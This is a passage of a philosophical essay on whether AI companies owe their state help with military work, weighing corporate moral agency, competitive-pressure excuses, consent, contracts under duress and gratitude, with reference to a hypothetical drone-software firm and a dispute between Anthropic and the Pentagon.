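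Defenders also point to cases where there seems to be nobody else to blame. Suppose Larkfield's board counts the votes on the two conditions and supplies the software, which proves unreliable and kills farmers. Tomas had warned them. Ines misjudged the software but opposed supplying it, and Ruth made an honest mistake. Perhaps none of them deserves much blame, yet the farmers' families might reasonably think that Larkfield has wronged them. But John Hasnas, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* that holding companies morally responsible achieves nothing useful that people could not achieve without it, and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. He is probably right that people can compensate the families and regulate drones without holding companies morally responsible. Honest mistakes can also have terrible results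 for which nobody is to blame.

The voting puzzle is therefore a better argument for corporate agency than the search for someone to blame. Werhane's middle position seems to me stronger than everyday blame requires. But it fits the evidence better than either extreme, because a company's policies can override its members' opinions even though the company depends on those members to notice moral reasons.

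A company's size also matters. Silver and Garofalo write in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature* that most defenders of corporate agency think a company needs a large workforce or a fairly complex way of making decisions to count as an agent, which rules out shell companies and sole proprietorships. A five-person start-up that sells drone software probably has no duties apart from those of its founders.

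### If only people have duties

If the sceptics are right, any duties to the state belong to executives, directors and shareholders. Salviato, whose doctoral thesis denies that companies are moral agents in their own right, distinguishes people who take a direct part in wrongdoing from people who are responsible for the corporate structure behind it. At Larkfield, the executive who signs the drone contract takes a direct part, while the directors who decided years ago that military sales needed no review are responsible for the structure.

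Executives still have their moral duties at work. An opinion piece in HuffPost asks why working for a firm would exempt them from obligations they already have, such as obeying the law, and it is hard to think of a good answer. If Larkfield received a valid order under the Defense Production Act, the people able to carry it out would have whatever duty there is to obey it. They might even owe more than compliance. *Cooperate, Comply, or Evade?* (Ostas, 2004) distinguishes laws whose spirit an executive should cooperate with from laws where mere compliance is enough. But executives can have a duty to honour a law's spirit only if the law exists.

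A civic duty is harder to transfer from a person to a firm. Suppose Ruth, as a citizen, ought to help defend her country. She can join the reserves or advise the ministry in her spare time. But Larkfield's engineers and money are not hers to give, so her duty does not show that she should commit them to the drone project. Shareholders also differ in their control over the company and their ties to the state. A founder with most of the votes can decide what the company does, while someone who owns a few shares through a pension fund may not know the company exists. A shareholder abroad may not be subject to the state's laws.

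### Obligations without a vote

A company cannot vote or be conscripted. Hasnas (2018), in *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?*, argues that if companies meet Pettit's requirements for moral agency, which are autonomy, normative judgment and self-control, then a liberal democracy should give them the vote. Hardly anyone wants that, so the argument makes the view that companies are moral agents less attractive.

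But responsibility does not normally bring a vote. Foreign residents are responsible agents, and most countries do not let them vote in national elections. Companies have an even weaker claim, because their members can already vote as individuals, and giving Larkfield a ballot would in effect give its owners a second one. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) explains that List and Pettit think groups should have legal rights and responsibilities, but more limited rights than individuals. American law is similar. Werhane notes that the Supreme Court has given companies rights to property, due process and free speech, and in 2010 let them pay for political advocacy, but they still have no vote.

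Obligations do not normally depend on having a vote. Tourists and seventeen-year-olds, who can't vote, should still stop at red lights. Political obligation always requires that someone be subject to the law and able to follow it, and a large company meets that condition more easily than most people do because it can hire lawyers and change its procedures. But there must also be some reason why the law binds. A theory that appeals to citizens' equal say in making the law will have trouble with companies, as it does with tourists, but a theory that treats incorporation as a bargain with the state does not require companies to vote.

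Hughes, in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, offers a reason to obey the law that applies particularly well to businesses. Every business demands that other people respect its claims to premises, equipment and money, and the law creates most of those claims. He adds a limited version of Kant's universal law test, which says that people should not act on a way of reasoning if endorsing it in others would defeat their own purposes. A firm that evades tax because it finds the tax unfair could not consistently object to shoplifters who steal from it because they find its behaviour unfair. Businesspeople must therefore obey what Hughes calls resource allocation laws, which define rights to use physical or financial resources, unless those laws are plainly unjust. He thinks this holds in undemocratic states too. Since the duty applies to the people who run the firm, the sceptics' arguments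 would not defeat it.

Hughes does not discuss military orders, but his argument probably covers some of them. An order to give the army priority use of a developer's computing capacity allocates a physical resource, much as a tax allocates money. His argument does not clearly extend to orders to drop usage restrictions or write new software, which concern what someone may do with a product or what work engineers must perform. He also limits it to lawbreaking out of self-interest or fear of unfair competition, and leaves the question of civil disobedience open. It therefore does not show that a developer would be wrong to defy an order on grounds of conscience.

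Companies' lack of a vote matters more when critics appeal to civic duty. Arguments that people should volunteer to defend their country usually start from citizenship, and a company is a citizen only in a loose sense. There is also the question of which state a multinational would belong to. The Defense Production Act is the closest thing to conscription for companies, but being subject to conscription doesn't imply a duty to volunteer.

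### "A rival will do it anyway"

Even a company that has moral duties may claim that competition excuses it from them. After the 2008 financial crisis, Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, told an Irish parliamentary inquiry that if the bank had stopped lending, competitors would have met its customers "with glee". AI developers can similarly argue that if they refuse a military contract, a competitor will take it. OpenAI, for example, announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon.

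Silver and Garofalo try to work out the limits of this excuse. They distinguish it from a justification, which means that the agent did nothing wrong. Someone with an excuse did wrong but should not be blamed. They model the excuse on Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which no common authority protects people from one another. Hobbes thought that morality could not require people to make themselves "prey to others". Silver and Garofalo derive two conditions from this. The agent must have no assurance that others will respect the norms that protect it, and breaking a norm must be necessary to protect its vital interests, such as survival.

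They argue that firms in a competitive market often meet the assurance condition. The state will prosecute a rival who blows up a factory, but not one who bankrupts its owner in a price war. They compare the market to *The Hunger Games*, where the rules exist to keep the contest going. The law and the welfare state protect employees' vital interests even if the firm collapses, so an executive who approves a wrongful sale cannot use the firm's excuse. An employee whose boss threatens dismissal may still be able to plead duress.

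A company can claim that competition excuses it from a duty only if it is a moral agent and its survival matters morally for its own sake. Even many defenders of corporate agency deny that a company's survival matters in this way. An executive who says that companies have no moral duties also cannot claim this excuse, since there would be no duties to be excused from.

Suppose Larkfield's directors believe that the software cannot tell soldiers from farmers, but they sell it because a rival would sell something just as bad. This does not meet Silver and Garofalo's conditions, because even if the farmers would die anyway, Larkfield's survival may not depend on the sale. Larkfield would have to show that losing the contract would leave it at a net competitive disadvantage serious enough to threaten its survival, and that no less unethical strategy could have prevented this. Most firms can survive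 without a particular contract. A developer of frontier models might argue that military revenue pays for its next model, and that it would lose all its other customers if it fell behind. That is possible, but the developer would have to provide evidence.

If the rival's software is worse, Larkfield can argue instead that selling the better system might save farmers' lives. That would be a reason to think the sale is right, rather than an excuse for a wrong. The argument's strength would depend on how much better Larkfield's software is and on whether refusing to sell might persuade the ministry to wait.

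Pressure from a government also differs from pressure from competitors. Anthropic expected the Pentagon's penalties to cost it billions of dollars in revenue, and OpenAI's willingness to sell was a much smaller threat. If Anthropic had wrongly given in, its natural excuse would have been duress. Silver and Garofalo add that people who helped bring about a wrong may have no standing to blame the wrongdoer. A ministry that threatened Larkfield with ruin could hardly condemn it later for selling software that it knew to be unsafe.

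A rival's willingness to sell has more force as a reason for refusing. If Larkfield's only duty is to help meet an urgent need, and another firm can meet that need equally well, Larkfield may not have to act. That condition may not hold in practice, since Hegseth's praise for Claude suggests that the Pentagon did not regard the models as interchangeable. Every firm might also wait for another to volunteer. And a rival's existence does not cancel a valid order from the ministry to Larkfield, although Larkfield can suggest that the ministry buy elsewhere.

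A firm might instead refuse because helping would cost too much while its rivals paid nothing. Silver and Garofalo think that short-term help in wartime rarely puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage. They make an exception where switching production is very expensive, as it was for some firms that could have made ventilators during the Covid pandemic. By that standard, competition might excuse a developer from retraining a large model for the army at its own expense, but not from lifting a contract term, which costs almost nothing. Anthropic argued instead that the uses themselves were wrong or unsafe, and it needs an excuse only if that argument fails.

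The case is different when rivals gain an advantage by breaking the law. Hughes imagines an industry where complying with a law costs more than any firm's profit margin, and one large producer ignores the law and cuts its prices. The others can sue, lobby for enforcement or try to shame the offender. If none of that works, Hughes thinks they must still obey resource allocation laws, even if doing so puts them out of business. On this view, if the state ordered every developer to reserve computing capacity for the army, and a rival secretly sold its share to commercial customers, Larkfield would still have to comply.

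Hughes allows some exceptions. Nobody has to obey a law if doing so would take away their only means of staying alive, and a custom can replace a law that the whole community has stopped taking seriously. He also thinks a firm may sometimes follow its rivals in breaking laws that are useful but not essential to business, such as limits on how long removal vans may park. Silver and Garofalo could still excuse a failing firm that broke a more important law, but they would agree that it had done wrong, that a court could punish it, and that its managers could not use the firm's excuse to defend themselves.

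The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that firms can use competitive pressure as an excuse only if they have lobbied for rules that would have removed it, and Silver and Garofalo agree that lobbying is usually too cheap to be a competitive burden. If Larkfield sells drones without human confirmation only because its rivals do, it should at least ask the legislature to require human confirmation from everyone.

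### What directors owe shareholders

Directors may also say that they have no right to spend shareholders' money on their own principles. The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known version of this argument in 1970, holding that executives are the owners' employees and should generally try to make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. By this reasoning, a director spends other people's money by accepting a loss-making military contract out of patriotism as well as by refusing a profitable one on grounds of conscience.

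Under the business judgment rule, American courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and with reasonable care. A board could refuse the drone contract because it might drive away engineers or customers, or accept it because the army pays reliably, and shareholders who disagreed would probably lose in court. Directors' duty to shareholders does not excuse disobeying a valid order, since Delaware courts treat directors who knowingly break the law for profit as disloyal to the company. That duty also gives the state no claim on the company, because directors owe it to shareholders, and a government does not become a shareholder merely because the company operates in its territory.

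Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. That benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity. The directors can therefore openly give weight to people who might be harmed by autonomous weapons, and to soldiers whom Claude might protect. Under Delaware law only shareholders, usually those with a substantial stake, can sue to enforce this balancing duty, so the Pentagon could not use the charter to force Anthropic to provide Claude. The charter refers to humanity rather than the United States, but someone who thinks that American military strength is good for humanity could argue from it that Anthropic should help.

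Public benefit status also affects the excuse from competition. Silver and Garofalo suggest that a firm's vital interests may depend on its purpose, so a company founded to develop AI safely might be defending a vital interest when it refuses an unsafe use. Anthropic argued this way when it appealed to its founding purpose. But a company writes its own charter, so it cannot escape a duty to others by including an objection there, just as it cannot avoid tax by declaring that its purpose is to keep its money. The charter can show that a refusal is sincere and that the directors had the authority to make it, but not whether the company owed the state its help, which depends on where such a duty could have come from.

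## Consent: incorporation, contracts and employment

A developer might owe its state help because it agreed to give it. Consent theories base political obligation on free and informed agreement, and they seem to suit companies better than people. A company exists only because its founders applied to a state to create it, whereas people don't choose the country they are born in. Companies also sign contracts with governments, and their engineers sign employment contracts and secrecy agreements. It is difficult, however, to find an agreement whose terms include helping the armed forces.

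Almost everyone accepts that consent can create a duty to obey. Consent theorists also make a claim that Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, identifies as the controversial part of their view: nobody has authority over a person who has not consented to it. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consent in the strict sense as giving someone a special right to act where only the consenter is normally free to act, which obliges the consenter not to interfere. For example, a patient who consents to an operation lets the surgeon do something that would otherwise be an assault.

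### Whether residents consent

Few citizens ever swear allegiance, so consent theorists have looked for less formal kinds of agreement. In the best-known attempt, the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), John Locke held that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, whether they own an estate, lodge there for a week or merely travel on the highway. This consent lasts only as long as the enjoyment does, so a landowner who sells up is free to join another commonwealth. Tacit consent also doesn't make anyone a member, because membership takes an express promise. Foreigners may therefore live under a government all their lives, and owe it obedience, without becoming its subjects. If Larkfield consented to its country's rule by renting an office there, then on Locke's account it has the same duty as a lodger to obey the law while it stays.

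David Hume objected in *Of the Original Contract* that people do not consent to a government just by staying where they were born. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule by staying when his only alternative is to leap into the ocean. Hume thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. A company is more like this foreigner than like the peasant, because its founders choose where to register it, often with a lawyer's advice. But Hume added that people expect less allegiance from such a settler than from a native.

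Simmons thinks silence can express consent, but only in the right setting. In his example, a company chairman proposes moving the next board meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has consented, because they all knew what he was asking, when they could object and when it would be too late. Objecting must also be reasonably easy, and the consequences for the objector must not be severe. If the chairman had asked objectors to cut off an arm, or to resign and forfeit their benefits, their silence would not count as consent. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), Simmons lists five conditions for binding consent of any kind: people must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent to do so and act voluntarily, and what they agree to must be morally acceptable.

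A company's mere presence in a country does not meet these conditions. No government asks resident firms whether they object to its rule, and a firm that did object could escape that rule only by moving abroad. Newer versions of consent theory also do not show that developers that refuse military work have consented. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, argues that people give express consent chiefly by seeking to vote, which companies cannot do. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, and a developer that publicly refuses the Pentagon and then sues it is actively dissenting.

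### The charter as a bargain

Incorporation is a better candidate than residence for an act of consent. On one old view, a company's charter is a bargain with the public. The state gives the company legal personality, an indefinite life and limited liability, so that shareholders can lose only what they invested, and the company gives the public something in return. This was close to the literal truth when kings and legislatures granted charters one at a time, often for a canal or a bridge. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court ruled that a charter was a contract, which New Hampshire could not rewrite on its own. Someone who holds this view could argue that, in return for its privileges, a developer should help defend the state that grants them.

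Chief Justice John Marshall described the exchange differently in that case. He wrote that governments create corporations for purposes they want to promote, and that the resulting benefit is usually all the public receives in return. By that reasoning, a developer gives the public its return by building useful AI, as a canal company did by running a canal.

Founders today bargain very little with the state when they incorporate. Anthropic, like most of the largest American companies, is registered in Delaware, where founders file a short certificate, name a local agent and pay a fee of around a hundred dollars. An ordinary company can describe its purpose as any lawful activity, and nobody asks the founders for a pledge. Bakeries file much the same certificate, so if filing it implied a promise to help the army, they would have made that promise too.

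Founders who incorporate in Delaware consent to follow its company law, pay an annual tax and accept later changes to the rules. They or their lawyers know about these duties, and the founders intend to take them on when they could have formed a partnership instead. Perhaps they also agree to obey the law in general, although most probably have nothing so broad in mind. It is much harder to read the certificate of incorporation as an agreement to sell the army something that no law requires them to sell.

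Any such agreement would also be with the wrong government, because Delaware granted Anthropic's charter and the federal government is responsible for national defence. Delaware is part of the union, so federal law binds every company registered there, and a defender of the agreement could fairly cite this when the federal government issues a valid order. But a request from the Pentagon is not federal law.

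Congress could create the missing bargain by offering developers a federal charter in return for a promise to supply the armed forces. In 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring such a charter, without the military promise, for every American company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The philosopher Harry Beran proposed a similar bargain for individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted states to ask their members openly to accept or refuse an obligation to obey the law. Those who refused could leave, secede or move to a territory reserved for dissenters. Critics doubt that this choice would be free. Founders might have an easier way out, such as registering abroad. But if Congress made the pledge unavoidable for anyone who builds advanced AI, it would be a legal requirement, and calling it an agreement would add little.

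### What a contract commits each side to

Contracts are the clearest evidence of consent. A software licence fits Simmons's strict definition of consent, since the developer gives the army a right to use something the developer could have withheld. Usage restrictions limit that right. If Larkfield licenses its software only for finding wounded soldiers, it has not consented to the ministry using the software to aim drones.

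In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court held that ordinary contract law generally governs the federal government's own agreements. The Pentagon made its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic as an "other transaction", a flexible form of procurement. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, explains that officials can negotiate the terms of these agreements, whereas standard defence contracts contain many compulsory clauses. The Pentagon could therefore have held out for other terms before accepting Anthropic's restrictions. Unless the two sides changed the agreement or it ended, it bound the Pentagon not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, just as it bound Anthropic to supply Claude. The later demand for "all lawful uses" was a proposal to change the agreement, which Anthropic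 could decline without breaking a promise.

Anthropic was bound in the same way. It could not have withdrawn Claude because it disliked a bombing campaign that its policy allowed, or imposed a third limit without the Pentagon's consent. The government usually reserves the right to end its agreements early, so the Pentagon could end this one, but it had to follow the terms until it did.

What an agreement requires can keep it from binding anyone. Simmons argues that a promise to help a villain with his villainy creates no obligation, but that an ordinary promise to the same villain does. John Rawls had held that consent to clearly unjust institutions never binds, because such institutions are themselves a kind of extortion. Simmons replied that an institution can do violence to others without forcing a particular person to agree to anything. On his view, a developer that freely sells payroll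 software to a brutal army has an obligation to deliver it, though its duty to oppose injustice may be stronger, but an agreement to pick out civilians as targets would create no obligation.

### How AI firms see defence contracts

Bowne, a lawyer serving in the US armed forces, studied why commercial AI firms do or don't work with the Pentagon. He invited 370 American firms to complete a survey, and 111 did. He then interviewed 15 senior people from these firms, including seven chief executives. Their employers ranged from start-ups with fewer than ten staff to some of the world's largest technology companies, and three of these companies did no business with the Pentagon.

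In the survey, about 65 percent of firms were at least somewhat comfortable with the Pentagon using their products for lethal purposes. About 11 percent were uncomfortable, and the rest were neutral. Nearly all the interviewees discussed ethics, but none said they would refuse a contract just because it was military. One executive from a large company said that the company would build cars for the military but probably not tanks, meaning that it would supply general tools but might refuse to make anything uniquely military. Several people from start-ups said that they would not supply technology for lethal use even if a human controlled it, though most interviewees would. A few worried that they would lose commercial customers if they did lethal work.

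They had stronger feelings about intellectual property. Several said they would refuse any contract giving the government unlimited rights to their technology, and one said such requirements made it an easy decision not to bid.

These findings probably understate the objections within AI firms, because the participants were volunteers, mostly executives, interviewed by a military officer. Bowne also finished the work in February 2023, three years before Anthropic's dispute. But the interviews show that executives regarded defence work as something they could accept or decline, depending on the terms. They turned down contracts for commercial reasons, whereas Anthropic turned down new terms for moral ones. If a duty to supply the military comes from consent, this difference does not matter, because neither they nor Anthropic had agreed.

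### Agreement under threat

Suppose Anthropic had signed on 27 February 2026, minutes before Hegseth's deadline. Simmons holds that consent creates no obligation if it is obtained through coercion, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. But hard bargaining is not necessarily coercion. If a ministry tells Larkfield to accept its terms or lose the ministry's business, it threatens only to withhold its own money. If it also threatens to make Larkfield's other customers leave, it threatens to take something it has no right to take. American contract law draws a similar distinction. A company can usually escape an agreement if an improper threat left it no reasonable alternative to signing.

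Hegseth made both kinds of threat. He was entitled to stop buying Claude, but no statute let him order military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. An agreement Anthropic signed for fear of losing the Pentagon's business would probably have bound it, but if it had signed for fear of losing the contractors' business, it would have had a good claim of duress. In practice it would have feared both, and a judge would have had to decide which threat left it without a reasonable choice. Anthropic would also have needed to object promptly, because a company that carries out a contract for months without protest may lose the right to cancel it.

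Officials may properly threaten to apply a valid law, just as a creditor may threaten to sue over a genuine debt. But the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act would have been improper if officials had known that the Act did not give them the power they claimed.

Some philosophers think that coerced agreements can bind. Thomas Hobbes held that people who submit to a conqueror consent to obey him. Margaret Gilbert argues that even the parties to a coerced agreement owe it to each other to keep it, though morality may require them to break it. Her view may explain why people feel betrayed when someone breaks a promise made at gunpoint, but it does not show that the feeling is justified.

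### What engineers agree to

An engineer who takes a job agrees to do roughly the work the company hired her for, under its managers' direction. She owes this to the company. If Larkfield signs a contract with the ministry, the ministry gains a claim against Larkfield but not against her.

How much she has agreed to depends partly on what she knew. Suppose Larkfield hired her to help rescuers find lost hikers, and two years later a manager asks her to write targeting code. Her contract may well let Larkfield reassign her, so refusing could breach it. But she had no reason to expect weapons work, and Simmons thinks consent may not bind people who were blamelessly ignorant of a crucial fact. A colleague who joined after newspapers had reported the drone contract could not claim the same ignorance. What she could lose by objecting also matters. An engineer on an employer-sponsored visa may have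 to leave the country if she loses her job, so her silence when the company takes on military work is weak evidence that she consents to it.

People who receive a US security clearance promise to keep secrets, but they do not promise to stay on a project or to build whatever the Pentagon wants. They undergo a background investigation and, before seeing classified material, sign a non-disclosure agreement that binds them for life. An engineer who leaves a classified programme on principle keeps that agreement as long as she does not reveal what was classified.

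Soldiers promise much more. American recruits swear to obey the orders of the president and their officers. Engineers at private companies take no such oath, with a partial exception for immigrants who have become US citizens. The naturalisation oath normally includes promises to bear arms, to perform noncombatant service and to do "work of national importance under civilian direction" when the law requires it. Even philosophers who think that most citizens have never consented to the state generally accept that such an oath can bind. A naturalised engineer may therefore have agreed to serve, while her American-born colleague has not. But her promise covers only what the law requires, so it would give her a further reason to obey a law that conscripted engineers but no reason to volunteer.

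### When refusing to consent is wrong

A developer's critics can admit that it never agreed to help and still say that it should have. Estlund argues that people are sometimes under an authority simply because they should have consented to it, a view he calls normative consent. He points out that consent can be void. Coercion voids it because the agreement does not express the person's will, but most consent theorists also think that nobody can become a slave by consenting, however sincerely. If moral reasons can void consent, Estlund proposes, they can also void a wrongful refusal, leaving the person under the same authority as if they had agreed.

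In Estlund's example, a flight attendant helping the injured after a crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse, and it seems absurd that such a refusal could free him from her authority. If she then sends him to fetch bandages when he correctly thinks that finding fresh water is more urgent, he should still fetch the bandages because she is in charge, unless the stakes are especially high. If he merely had a duty to follow good leadership, he could ignore her whenever she was mistaken.

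A similar case could arise in war. Suppose an army invades Larkfield's country and the government puts a civil defence office in charge of all aerial searches for survivors. Larkfield's directors refuse to take its instructions because they prefer their own search plan. On Estlund's theory, the office would probably still have authority over them, even when it made small mistakes. But *Normative Consent and Authority* adds that authority is normally limited in scope and that other reasons can defeat it. The office could not use the emergency to take over Larkfield's product design for the next ten years.

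Gopal Sreenivasan objects that consent is not needed to explain such cases. Whatever makes it wrong for Joe to refuse, such as the passengers' injuries and the attendant's training, could give her authority directly. Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, answers that nobody has properly worked out this simpler theory. He argues by analogy that a critic of the rule that you may take someone's car only if you have a contract must do more than suggest that some other theory might let you take it without one. Estlund also thinks his theory respects people's wills, because it puts them under authority only if they have consented or would be wrong to refuse.

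Sreenivasan seems to have the stronger argument. Joe's case has a simpler explanation. He has a duty to help the injured, and rescues go badly when everyone follows their own plan, so he should follow the trained attendant even when she makes small mistakes. Normative consent also does little to respect Joe's will, since he ends up under the attendant's authority whether he agrees or not. Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, likewise concludes that consent theories keep too few of consent's virtues to vindicate political obligation.

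Even if Estlund is right, his theory does not help Anthropic's critics much. It voids only wrongful refusals, so they would first have to show that Anthropic was wrong to refuse "all lawful uses", which is what they want to prove. His theory also concerns authority, and Amodei had already accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Anthropic refused permission to use its product in two ways, and Estlund accepts that a refusal of permission normally stands even when it is wrong. If someone ought to let another person touch them but says no, the other person still may not do it. Similarly, if Anthropic was wrong to withhold Claude from autonomous weapons, its critics could blame it, but the Pentagon would not have gained the right to use Claude as though Anthropic had signed.

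## Gratitude and fair play: whether public benefits create a debt

People can owe something for benefits even if they never agreed to give anything in return. A patient whose neighbour nursed her through an illness owes the neighbour at least thanks. Similarly, a developer may have benefited greatly from its country, and some critics say it should now give something back, even if it never promised to help the armed forces.

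### Palantir's claim

The clearest recent version of this argument comes from Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), its chief executive, Alexander Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska, argue that the technology sector has an "affirmative obligation to support the state that made its rise possible". In April 2026 the company posted a 22-point summary, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, which opens by claiming that Silicon Valley owes the country "a moral debt" and that its "engineering elite" must take part in national defence.

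Karp and Zamiska support this with history. For a time after the Second World War, factories in Santa Clara County, California, built all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division made the first personal computers possible, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites. The US Air Force supported the psychologist Joseph Licklider's 1960 paper on how people and computers might work together, and two years later he joined the military research agency now called DARPA, whose projects led to the internet and satellite navigation. In a sympathetic review, Dessauer, in *America’s Discontent with Democracy*, adds search engines and self-driving cars to the list. The argument can be set out as follows:

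1. The US government, and especially its military, paid for much of the research and production from which Silicon Valley grew.
2. Those who owe their success to someone's support owe that supporter a return.
3. The return that American technology companies and engineers owe is help with defending the country.
4. So they ought to take part in its defence, including by building AI weapons.

The first premise is broadly true. Most of the difficulty is in the third, since someone can admit a debt and propose to meet it another way. A defence of Karp in The American Mind compares him with the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, who also thought that rich industrialists had a moral duty to society but wanted them to fulfil it through philanthropy.

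Karp and Zamiska also credit Silicon Valley's rise to the protection of individual rights against the state, which they say took its modern form in the West. If that protection helped make the industry possible, so did the freedom to refuse the government. Some of Palantir's arguments do not depend on a debt. For example, the company warns that America's adversaries will build AI weapons whether or not Americans do. If that is a good reason to build them, it applies equally to a firm that never received public money.

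Palantir has an obvious interest in this argument. After staff protests, Google declined in 2018 to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and Palantir took on the work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*). Karpf (2026), in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, calls the book "little more than a recruitment brochure". But an interested party can have a good argument, and this one could also hurt Palantir's business. If other developers took its advice, it would have more competitors. It may also lose foreign customers. Görgen (2026), in *Palantir’s ‘Manifesto’ and the Digital Sovereignty of Other Nations*, asks how Washington would react if a Brazilian company with contracts in American public health declared that it had a duty to defend Brazil. The Next Web reports that Germany's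 military has rejected Palantir and that France is replacing it with a French rival.

Brown (2026), in *This Big Tech Firm Wants To Reinstate the Draft*, objects from a libertarian position that companies owe Americans nothing beyond the goods and services they sell them. She thinks the alternative is companies doing the state's bidding in thanks for being allowed to exist. She is right that a state does a company no favour by letting it exist. But her position is too sweeping, because a founder whose early research was funded by a public grant has received public money that was not payment for goods or services.

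Hudson's column in the Deseret News (2026) makes a better criticism because it grants the first two premises. Hudson, who teaches at a school of government in Texas, agrees that Silicon Valley owes the country a great deal but denies that companies can repay it by "profiting from huge, lucrative Department of Defense contracts". She would have them stop harming children, fighting regulation and taking other people's creative work. Tanner Greer's review in American Affairs, *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite*, unintentionally supports her point about contracts, because it describes an earlier business elite that spent money on a war effort, whereas contractors earn money from one. Greer complains that Karp and Zamiska sermonise without explaining how to turn engineers into patriots, and he describes how the earlier elite rallied to the Union in the American Civil War. John D. Rockefeller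 sponsored thirty soldiers from Cleveland, and members of a Philadelphia club outfitted nine regiments.

### What gratitude can require

The idea that citizens owe their state for its benefits goes back at least to Plato's *Crito*. When Crito offers to help Socrates escape from prison before his execution, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens objecting that he owes them his birth, upbringing and education. They compare their claim on him to a father's, and say he must go to war if the city sends him, unless he can persuade the city that it is wrong. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on political obligation found a hint of gratitude theory in this passage, while the current one reads it as an argument from membership. On either reading, the laws demand obedience to orders, and a developer that the state has only invited to cooperate is not under orders.

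Not every kind of gratitude involves a debt. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on gratitude include being grateful that it did not rain on one's wedding day and being grateful to someone who tried to help. The first creates no debt because there is no one to repay. Similarly, an engineer may be glad that the internet exists without owing anyone a service for it. She can owe the state a debt of gratitude only if it acted as her benefactor.

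Simmons argued in 1979 that a debt of gratitude requires more than a benefit. The benefactor must have made some special effort or sacrifice, and must have acted deliberately and for the right kind of reason. The recipient must also have wanted the benefit, or at least not have had it forced on them without justification. Military support for early computing does poorly on the condition about reasons. The Pentagon paid for computer networks and missile electronics to compete with the Soviet Union, and the fortunes that later founders made were a side effect. If a farmer drains his own field and the neighbour's cellar dries out, the neighbour hardly owes him a debt. A public grant that pays a particular student to develop her own idea is much closer to a favour.

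Simmons also doubts that anyone can owe gratitude to an institution, because he thinks institutions lack motives. Anthropic's critics need not accept this. If they think a company can betray its country, they already believe that organisations can act for reasons, and a legislature debating a research budget can do so at least as well as a company's board.

A. D. M. Walker's 1988 version avoids some of these problems because it does not treat obedience as a repayment. He held that people should not act against the interests of those who have benefited them. Every citizen has benefited from the state, and breaking the law damages the state's interests, since a state cannot function if people ignore its laws. Citizens therefore have an obligation of gratitude to obey. Powell finds this weak because, as Walker admits, other moral reasons can outweigh such an obligation. But political obligation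 can be outweighed on almost any theory, and a developer with only a modest reason to refuse would still have to obey.

Walker's principle requires less of developers than Palantir would like. It would count against selling a model to a hostile army or sabotaging one already in use. It would probably count against abandoning the Pentagon without warning, which Amodei never proposed to do. But declining to provide someone with a new service is different from acting against their interests, even if they would be better off with it. Otherwise, a man whose friend once lent him money would wrong the friend by not giving him a car. The principle also concerns the state's interests, which may differ from what its officials want. For example, mass surveillance of Americans might serve a defence secretary but harm the republic.

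Even someone who owes a real debt of gratitude rarely owes a particular act in return. Suppose an aunt pays for her niece's medical training. The niece would be ungrateful if she never visited or refused to lend her aunt money in hard times, but the aunt cannot choose which hospital her niece works in. If the aunt collapses at dinner, the niece must treat her, but she would have to treat a stranger too. The duty comes mainly from the emergency, though gratitude makes neglecting it worse.

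Suppose Larkfield's founder built its search software on doctoral research that a public grant paid for. He might reasonably show gratitude by licensing the software cheaply to the mountain rescue service, but the grant would not entitle the defence ministry to demand a targeting system. If an invasion began and only Larkfield could help, the grant would make a refusal look worse, much as the aunt's fees do.

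States that fund research can also set the return they want in advance, as the United States does. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies may usually own the inventions they make with federal money, but the government keeps a free licence to use them. That licence does not cover everything a company later builds. Congress could have asked for more, such as requiring grant holders to accept defence work, so a grant holder who meets the terms Congress chose has some grounds to think it owes nothing more for the money.

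A defender of the older theory might object that these criticisms consider gratitude alone. In a blog post, branemrys (2025) makes this complaint about critics of the theory, saying that its supporters also rely on justice and on observance, an old name for the respect due to people in authority. Those additional reasons may rescue the duty to obey, but they have little to do with past benefits, on which Karp and Zamiska rest their claim.

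### Fair play and the security umbrella

Karp and Zamiska also argue that many of the engineers best able to build AI weapons live in a culture that enjoys "the protection of the American security umbrella" but bears none of its costs. This accusation of free riding relies on the principle of fair play.

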